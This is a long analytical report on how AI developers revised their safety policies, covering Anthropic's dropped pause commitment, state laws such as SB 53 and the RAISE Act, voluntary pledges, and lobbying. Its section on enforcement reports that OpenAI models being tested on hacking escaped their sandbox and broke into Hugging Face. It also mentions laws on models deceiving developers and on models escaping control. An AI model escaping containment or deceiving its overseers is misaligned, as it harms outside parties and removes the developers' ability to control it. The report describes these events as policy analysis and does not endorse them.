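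According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if competitors did not match them. Under Version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic could have kept the old policy and used the exception later. Karnofsky thinks this would have taught other companies that they can drop a commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient. He also doubts that it would have alarmed anyone, because the evidence of danger would still have been ambiguous. He preferred to change the policy openly before the old one forced a decision.

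### Had Anthropic made a promise?

The strongest criticism of version 3.0 concerns how staff had described the earlier policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses to the mast. He quoted an old exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy.

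Hubinger replied that he had been explaining what the text required and had not said that it would never change. This is a fair reading of some of his words, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would actually pause. The answer depended partly on whether Anthropic would remove the requirement first.

Hubinger also said he had always expected such policies to reduce risk mainly by becoming law. He now considered that extremely unlikely, so he thought people should put less faith in the policies. Anthropic's announcement offers some support for this view of the original aim, because it lists informing AI laws among the company's original hopes for its policy. Legislators did adopt part of the idea by requiring companies to publish frameworks, but Karnofsky says no government has come close to requiring a pause or specific, ambitious safeguards.

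In an exchange reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy's commitments to dismiss critics and recruit people worried about safety. He said they had also used the commitments to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. If he is right about this, the policy helped to forestall a law.

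Thomas answered that the aim had been the opposite, to make if-then rules easier to legislate by showing that they worked in practice. Both claims can be true, because a policy meant to make a law easier to pass can still make legislators feel less need for one. Thomas conceded more on the first charge, saying that many employees, including himself, had shown "pretty poor judgement" in making the commitments sound more ironclad than they were.

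Most of these critics do not think Anthropic should have kept the policy. Habryka called it obviously unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but should still be held accountable for breaking its promises. Mowshowitz preferred an open change to a quiet breach later, but argued that Anthropic should now call its plans intentions instead of commitments. He said he would admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

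In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Whether six weeks is an extended pause is debatable, but the company was evidently still willing to delay a model after dropping its general promise to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing for a slower pace and for laws with speed limits.

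In GovAI's assessment of version 3.0, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund cautiously supported the change after a negative first reaction. They argued that if Anthropic reached a threshold without adequate safeguards, it could either keep its promise to pause and fall behind, or use its escape clause, which would give it an incentive to play down the extra risk from its models. They thought it better to drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they considered the loss smaller than many critics did.

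Williams and Freund also raised objections that the company's stated reasons do not cover. They argued that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation that would bind everyone. It could also have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain level. These promises would require little sacrifice, so fear of falling behind does not explain why Anthropic did not make them. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

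### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's clause about competitors, added in April 2025, lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Zhu's collection, which runs to July 2026, contains no later revision of OpenAI's framework.

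Google DeepMind's clause concerns how much risk its model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. For example, if anyone can already get the same help with a cyberattack elsewhere, Google DeepMind can argue that releasing its own model adds little risk.

Anthropic's appendix on competitors can also make its obligations stricter. Besides its two promises to delay, the company says it will make a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that is significantly better than its own and would cost it no more to implement, though it does not have to delay a model to do so.

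The clauses also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous system before it can lower its safeguards, so the safeguards stay in place if it is unsure. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, including their unfinished models. It admits that it will often lack this information, in which case it can usually go ahead. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

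A single careless developer could therefore weaken the commitments of several others. OpenAI requires its safeguards to stay stronger than those of the worst competitor. This limits how far it can weaken them, but it could still weaken them a lot if that competitor has almost none.

### How much weight to give these reasons

| Stated reason | Explanation it best supports | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
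| Evidence about thresholds is ambiguous | Learning from experience | Uncertainty could justify stricter rules instead |
| The political climate is against regulation | Competition, and possibly the threat of rules | The climate had changed long before, and state laws were arriving |
| One company cannot meet the requirements alone | Competition | Karnofsky had expected part of the problem from the start |
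| The old policy distorted risk assessment | Learning from experience | Outside assessors might have reduced the distortion |
| Competitors may release dangerous models without safeguards | Competition | Anthropic changed its policy before this had happened |

None of these reasons supports the risk explanation, since nobody at Anthropic argued that the company could drop the pause because its models had become less dangerous.

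The political climate is the stated reason most relevant to whether policies follow regulatory pressure, but it is consistent with two different motives. In the forestalling model, a company loosens its policy when a law becomes unlikely because it no longer needs to prevent one. Anthropic says that it wanted regulation, and that without it a pause would let competitors overtake it. Either motive would lead to looser policies as regulation became less likely. If a strict law binding every developer looked likely, however, a company trying to forestall it would tighten its policy and oppose the bill, while a company worried about its competitors would support the bill and could keep its promises with less risk of falling behind once the law passed. A company's lobbying is therefore better evidence of its motive than its explanation of its policy.

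Karnofsky denies that regulation prompted the rewrite, but he says things might be different if there were broad political will to slow AI down. Another employee, Sam Bowman, wrote that Anthropic had "misjudged what the environment would look like", and Hubinger thinks the policies depended on becoming law. Their statements suggest that weak prospects for regulation made the old policy harder to sustain, even if no particular political event prompted the change.

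All of these people work for Anthropic, and they were explaining a decision that had already drawn criticism or was likely to. Their reasons deserve more weight when they are embarrassing to the company, like the pressure on risk assessments, or when outsiders can check them, like the difficulty of stopping state-backed hackers. Karnofsky notes that his colleagues describe the change differently because they had understood the original policy differently. The revision also needed approval from the chief executive and the board, so there may not have been a single reason for it.

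The explanations are also incomplete. GovAI points out that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its list without saying why, and Anthropic's broad argument about competition does not explain each of the 56 loosenings that Zhu counted. Neither the announcement nor Karnofsky mentions a fear of penalties for breaking published promises, but a company worried about penalties would have little reason to say so. Anthropic did keep the policy separate from the law. A footnote in version 3.0 says the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning "rather than adopting any specific statutory definition", and that separate documents deal with laws such as SB 53.

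## What changed when laws made published policies enforceable

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer under SB 53 for failing to follow its own published framework. This gives companies a new reason to revise their promises, and it gave Anthropic a practical reason to keep its safety policy separate from the documents it wrote for the law.

### What the laws require

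The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law leaves the thresholds, the frequency of testing and any conditions for a pause to the company, so a company could cover all ten topics and still promise very little.

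The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", a term the law does not define, it has thirty days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not have to warn anyone beforehand. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the other steps it took under the framework.

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. A company violates the law if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Outsiders would struggle to discover most breaches, but the law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a breach to the attorney general.

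From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. When Governor Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, her office announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted a law with similar elements, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws by the think tank AEI.

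The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is compulsory. Zhu notes that signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. A sample framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the code has separate sections for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding which are acceptable.

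The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### How an ambitious promise becomes a liability

Enforceable policies give companies an incentive to make vaguer commitments. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, which led only to a few sentences in a published review. If a framework covered by SB 53 contained the same three-month deadline, the same delay could be a violation. A competitor that had promised only to test "regularly" could test once a year without breaking its word, so the law could penalise the company that tested four times as often.

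A company in Anthropic's position can spend more on meeting its deadlines, make them vaguer, or move them to a document that the law does not cover. A company with no framework has to write one, but it need not include a deadline. The law is therefore likely to strengthen the weakest policies and weaken the strongest ones. This differs from Laufer and colleagues' model of weak safety floors, in which a developer does less safety work because the law makes another company do it.

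SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening its framework. A company that expects to break a promise can change it first and publish the justification up to thirty days later. It risks a fine only for breaking a promise that is still in force, so it has a reason to revise early any promises it doubts it can keep.

The fine is small. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, contrasts it with Anthropic's revenue, which was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in less than half an hour. A company may still delete a promise to avoid a small fine if keeping the promise brings little benefit. A lawsuit would also take up executives' time, damage the company's reputation and perhaps force it to hand over internal documents.

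### What companies did with their documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply. The company said the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

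The compliance framework is broader than the voluntary policy in some respects. It covered radiological and nuclear threats, which are part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic dropped those threats from its voluntary policy two months later. In March 2026, Anthropic added preliminary risk tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the EU code. Legal requirements probably broadened Anthropic's published commitments in these areas.

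In other areas, the compliance framework follows the voluntary policy. Anthropic revised the framework's risk tiers six days after it published version 3.0 of the policy. In July, it changed the framework's threshold for automated AI research to match a change it had made to the policy sixteen days earlier. The changelog that Zhu reproduces gives brief reasons for such changes, including better alignment with "our evolving threat models". Anthropic can therefore still change the thresholds, even though they are now enforceable, by revising its voluntary policy and then updating the framework to match.

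OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and kept its Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that a watchdog had accused the company in February of violating SB 53, which OpenAI denied. The dispute depended on the wording of the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI had reason to want a document written with the law in mind. But it published the new framework about two months before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, which could explain the date equally well.

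xAI kept a single document, the one it had renamed in December 2025. The revision it published six months later looks more like legal drafting. In place of its 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK benchmark, which outsiders could check, xAI put "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that include "a margin of security", wording close to that of the EU code. A model with a dishonesty rate of 51% would have broken the old rule, but under the new one xAI decides what is acceptable. The change fits the legal-exposure explanation well, though xAI may also have concluded that the old number was a poor measure of danger.

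Microsoft's February 2026 revision is the clearest case of a company lowering a commitment to the legal minimum. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it moved from six-monthly to yearly reviews "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft could have kept its old promise and complied with both. The change matters little in itself, since Microsoft can still review its framework more often, but it is useful evidence because the company cited regulation as its reason for promising less.

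Meta's April 2026 revision, by contrast, mostly added commitments, 57 in all. SB 53 may explain many of them, because a company must now describe its approach to all ten topics, even those its earlier policy didn't cover. But Zhu did not match the additions to the law's list, so it is unknown how many were due to the law.

Legal exposure could also have contributed to Meta's most controversial loosening. Meta's old rule, "Do not release," left little room for argument if the company released a model anyway. The new rule allows release if Meta has "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards can withstand attack, and a violation would be harder for a regulator to prove. But Meta also had a simpler reason for the change, since it can now release models it would previously have had to withhold.

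### One commitment in two documents

Zhu matched a passage on security audits in Anthropic's old policy to one in the compliance framework. In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic committed to developing plans to audit its security programme and share the findings with management. It expected these to include independent checks of its risk assessments and an audit of a sample of its security controls. It also expected periodic tests by "industry-renowned" experts recognised in competitions.

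Version 3.0 of the policy no longer contains this passage. In the July 2026 compliance framework, Anthropic writes that its security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". It mentions penetration testing, outside risk assessments and rehearsals for security incidents, but not the testers' qualifications or any report to management.

The new wording is firmer in one way, because Anthropic now states that the tests happen. Before, it promised plans and described what it expected of them. SB 53 also makes the new passage enforceable, but a breach would be harder to prove because almost any regular testing with some independent review would satisfy it. Hiring little-known testers would have fallen short of the old text. Zhu counts the move as a loosening because the commitment left the policy, though a reader who cares more about enforceability than detail could reasonably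 disagree.

### Are compliance documents thin by design?

Gallagher presents the findings of the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies and has a harsher view of the compliance framework. The group says the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic's detailed commitments are in a document without legal force, while its legally binding document is vague. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

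The security passage partly supports this charge. It is vague, but it describes a practice that Anthropic could be fined for abandoning. The claim about Anthropic's intentions is harder to establish, since the company might also have wanted one document it could use to comply with several laws.

Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the grounds that it sets a minimum for everyone. It wrote that by making existing practices compulsory, the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies. On this view, the law forces the weakest companies to improve, while others can still promise more in voluntary documents. A company might stop publishing ambitious goals if a law made everything it published enforceable.

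Others defend the law's flexibility. Gallagher cites policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers it arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. AEI likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical standards but does not want companies to write them either, and instead proposes an expert body overseen by government, like the one that sets American accounting standards.

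Two months after praising SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly retreating from their safety commitments, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It did so openly, but the promise was in its voluntary policy, which Anthropic treats as separate from the framework the law requires. SB 53 therefore did little to protect the commitment that critics valued most.

This separation also makes legal exposure a weaker explanation for dropping the pause. If Anthropic believed that the voluntary policy was already outside the law, fear of a fine gave it little reason to delete the promise. Some risk remained, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements, in any document, about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and a court might not let a company choose which of its safety policies counts as its framework. But Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite more than seven months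 before Newsom signed SB 53.

There is only limited evidence that SB 53 raised standards at the weakest companies. The best examples are Meta's additions and xAI's December 2025 revision. All twelve developers in Zhu's collection published their first policies before the law passed, so none of them wrote its first policy because of it. Five of the twelve had not revised their policies by July 2026, though SB 53 may not cover all of them.

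How detailed a framework must be also remains unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering the government to verify their claims. More than ten months after the law took effect, the report still listed the level of detail among the choices California faces at the beginning of implementation. It also concluded that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Companies therefore had discretion before the state had fully developed its means of checking how they used it.

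The report's contributors know the subject well, and several have since joined organisations with a stake in it. One writer now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives incident reports. Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

### Before and after January 2026

Zhu compared policy revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect. After the law took effect, the share of changes that loosened policies fell only slightly, and readers could identify a smaller share of the changes from the companies' own accounts.

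| Measure | Before 1 January 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loosenings, as a share of changes to existing commitments | 113 of 144 (78%) | 117 of 162 (72%) |
| Unidentified changes, strict reading | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |
| Unidentified changes, lenient reading | 35 of 153 (23%) | 83 of 239 (35%) |

The first row covers six revisions on each side of the date. The other two rows exclude xAI, which published no accounts of its changes, leaving three revisions before and five after. There are too few revisions to show that the law caused either change, especially since the companies in the two groups differ. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a revision with an account on each side, and their unidentified shares moved in opposite directions. On the strict reading, the share rose from 56% to 67% at Anthropic and fell from 75% to 48% at Google DeepMind.

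The comparison also includes documents that the law may not cover. Anthropic's figures come from its voluntary policy, and Naver, a South Korean company, may fall outside SB 53.

Even where the law applies, a company can give a reason for a revision without explaining most of what changed. In its changelog, Microsoft cites regulatory obligations but does not mention that reviews will become less frequent. On the strict reading, it left 18 of the 21 changes in that revision unidentified, the highest share of any company.

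xAI's June 2026 revision raises a more basic question about compliance. It made 44 material changes, including additions, and Zhu found no published explanation for any of them. If xAI published no justification within thirty days, it appears to have missed a legal deadline, unless it could argue that the revision as a whole was not a material modification. Its December revision raised no such problem because xAI published it two days before the duty began.

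### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced a fine under SB 53. The law's reporting rules did not cover the first major incident after it took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that companies have to report such incidents only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. SB 53 has a separate category for models that deceive their developers, but it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

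*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold. Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, had told KQED that he still considered the law strong, but by September he was arguing that Newsom should have chosen the original bill, SB 1047.

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI, and in late September he served the company with a subpoena. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of obstructing his investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking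 spree* (2026).

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Its title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes.

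If the state wins on these grounds, a separate compliance document will protect companies less than it may seem to, because they could still face lawsuits over misleading safety claims in a voluntary policy or even a blog post. Companies would then have a reason to promise less in all their public statements, though they could also reduce the risk by keeping their promises.

Bonta is also seeking a stricter law. He and a state senator have introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Companies in California therefore once again have a proposed law to try to forestall, while the existing law penalises them for breaking their promises.

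## Pledges to governments and lobbying while bills were pending

A developer that wants to prevent a law has to persuade politicians or voters that it is restraining itself. Its pledges to governments and its lobbying are therefore more direct evidence about the threat explanation than its safety policy is. Besides the Seoul commitments, the leading developers made joint pledges in July 2023, September 2026 and December 2026.

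### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have employees and outsiders test their models by attacking them, share information about dangers, protect unreleased model weights and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to watermark AI-generated audio and images, report what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The promises about specific models initially covered only models more powerful than any then available.

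When the companies made the pledge, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and the White House said it was drafting an executive order and would seek legislation. The companies said they would keep their promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so the pledge looks more like a stopgap before a law than a replacement for one. It did not prevent Biden's executive order, which followed three months later. Trump later revoked that binding order but left the voluntary pledge in place.

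The White House set up no way of checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check this from public documents. They used the pledge's wording to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

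The average score was 53%.

| Signed | Scores |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's text and 23% in its detailed results. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which gets zero in the text and full marks in the detailed results. The table above uses the detailed results, which are probably right because they match the overall average of 53%.

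The best result, 92% for watermarking, is inflated because half the companies received all four watermarking points despite making no audio or image models. Those four points are 13% of the 30 available, equal to Apple's total score.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. A point could also be easy to earn. Meta received one for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

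Wang and colleagues also did not score the companies' practices before July 2023, so the results can't show whether the pledge changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies have to do that to sell them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. These six may already have been following the pledged practices when they signed, just as the large chemical companies in Responsible Care were already cutting emissions.

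### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. It is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, staff with the authority to oversee them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the results. The companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

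In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require licensed outside evaluators to assess AI companies. In August, Fortune (2026) described Washington as getting closer every day to a federal framework for AI. The accord offered a voluntary version of one of the bill's main requirements, with no auditor licensing and no penalties. A company that wanted to make the bill look unnecessary would probably offer something like this.

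Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea for the accord while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, then circulated a draft, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Zuckerberg called the result "an accord that the whole industry could come to". In the experiments on voters and officials described earlier, voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation most when a whole industry joined. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

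But the companies probably had little to forestall in Washington that autumn. Trump opposed federal legislation and promised on the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes Congress as being at an impasse and the accord as a stopgap. The accord also left room for a law, stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. The White House had its own reason to want an agreement, since voters were worried about AI and the midterm elections were five weeks away. The agreement was lenient, with one page of promises, no penalties and no timetable. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a company facing a weak negotiator can get a lenient deal by waiting.

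The companies added a timetable on 3 December, a month after the elections produced a Democratic-led Congress. According to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by the end of 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. A board committee should also have met by then to review compliance, though Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" for this. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

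The new dates tightened the pledge just as a stricter law became more likely, as the threat explanation predicts. But Trump had not yet named anyone to oversee the accord when the companies signed it, so setting a timetable may simply have been the next job for his task force. It is also unclear how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them, and The Next Web reports that the pledges remain voluntary.

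### The Dumfries House Principles

In the same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed ten AI principles in Britain. King Charles had invited them to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. The signatories promised AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control. They also endorsed prudence, fairness, human dignity and environmental protection.

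These principles do not appear to have been a substitute for any particular bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had called for international cooperation on AI a few days before, but such a call places little burden on companies. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone, and no inspector or deadline has been announced. An outsider would struggle to prove that a developer had breached them.

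Developers will evidently sign general promises even when there is little threat of a law, so a pledge is weak evidence that they fear one. The timing of the pledges adds little. The Seoul commitments and the first two White House pledges all came while legislators were considering binding rules, but at least one legislature has been doing so in almost every month since mid-2023. The dates of policy revisions are hard to interpret for the same reason. All four pledges also had a prominent host (a president, a king or an international summit), and companies may sign partly because refusing is awkward.

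### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Lobbying on bills is more informative, because a company has to say which rules it would accept. Several developers had already promised much of the testing and many of the safeguards that SB 1047 would have required.

Anthropic's position on the bill changed during the summer of 2024. In July, it told California legislators in a letter that it would support the bill if they amended it. It objected to creating a new state agency and to penalizing companies for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. It preferred to hold companies liable after a catastrophe, with the quality of their safety plans counting for or against them. Legislators accepted some of its requests, and on 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of this.

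At the time, Anthropic's own policy required it to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready, yet it asked California not to enforce that kind of precaution until after a disaster. Anthropic argued that the science was too young for a state agency to know which precautions to demand. This objection is reasonable, but it could apply equally to a company's confidence in its own rules.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright. Of all the lobbying on the bill, this came closest to a company opposing a law that would make its own promises binding. In August 2024, OpenAI told Senator Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision and that the bill would require companies to do what they had already committed to doing.

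Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta, which released its model weights, objected more specifically to being held responsible for what others did with modified copies. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company, xAI, had no safety policy at the time and later published a weak one. Support for a law therefore doesn't indicate how strict a company's own promises are.

Developers resisted SB 53 less than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI didn't oppose the principle of a transparency law, but in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared companies some duplicated work and left California with less to enforce. SB 53 lets each company set its own standards, while SB 1047 would have let the state judge whether a company's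 precautions were good enough. This difference may explain the weaker resistance better than any change in the companies' attitude to regulation.

### Political spending

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, while calling for a federal law. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had started that August with more than $100 million in pledged support. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Before the signing, it had already chosen as its first target Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state Assembly and was running for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations do not establish OpenAI's position, but he also signed the September 2026 accord for OpenAI.

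Meta set up its own committees in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

Anthropic announced that donation twelve days before it dropped its promise to pause. A company that had made the promise only to keep regulation away would have little reason to donate money in support of regulation later. The donation therefore supports the competition explanation for version 3.0 more than the threat explanation, though it doesn't settle how strict a law Anthropic wanted.

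### Federal preemption and Anthropic's leaked bill

In 2025, Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it could leave nobody overseeing a fast-moving technology. He asked for a national transparency standard instead, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. By June 2026, he was also proposing compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law "at least as strong" as the proposal's own framework.

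OpenAI published its own federal blueprint that month, which included evaluations for severe risks and comparable transparency reports. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the obligations it listed had to be introduced in sequence and depended on prerequisites that the blueprint left out. A company can endorse demanding rules with little immediate burden if they cannot take effect until the government has done a lot of other work.

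On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

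Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm to its developer and users, but the draft would not instruct it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

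The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim thought it had good provisions on company security, and it covered models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Its damage thresholds, which critics considered too high, came from California law and are far below Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe.

On the burden of proof, Anthropic asked Congress for less in the draft than it recommends to its own industry in its safety policy. Version 3.0 of the policy says the developer of a very dangerous model should show that the risk is contained, though Anthropic will not commit to doing so alone. Under a federal law it would not have to act alone, yet the draft would require the government to show that the model was dangerous.

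Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered critics of the draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft put ideas from the June framework into legal language because congressional offices wanted to see them, and did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws to leave states a role in evaluator standards and in regulating whether a company can shut a model down. He defended the role of the courts, saying the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". In December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

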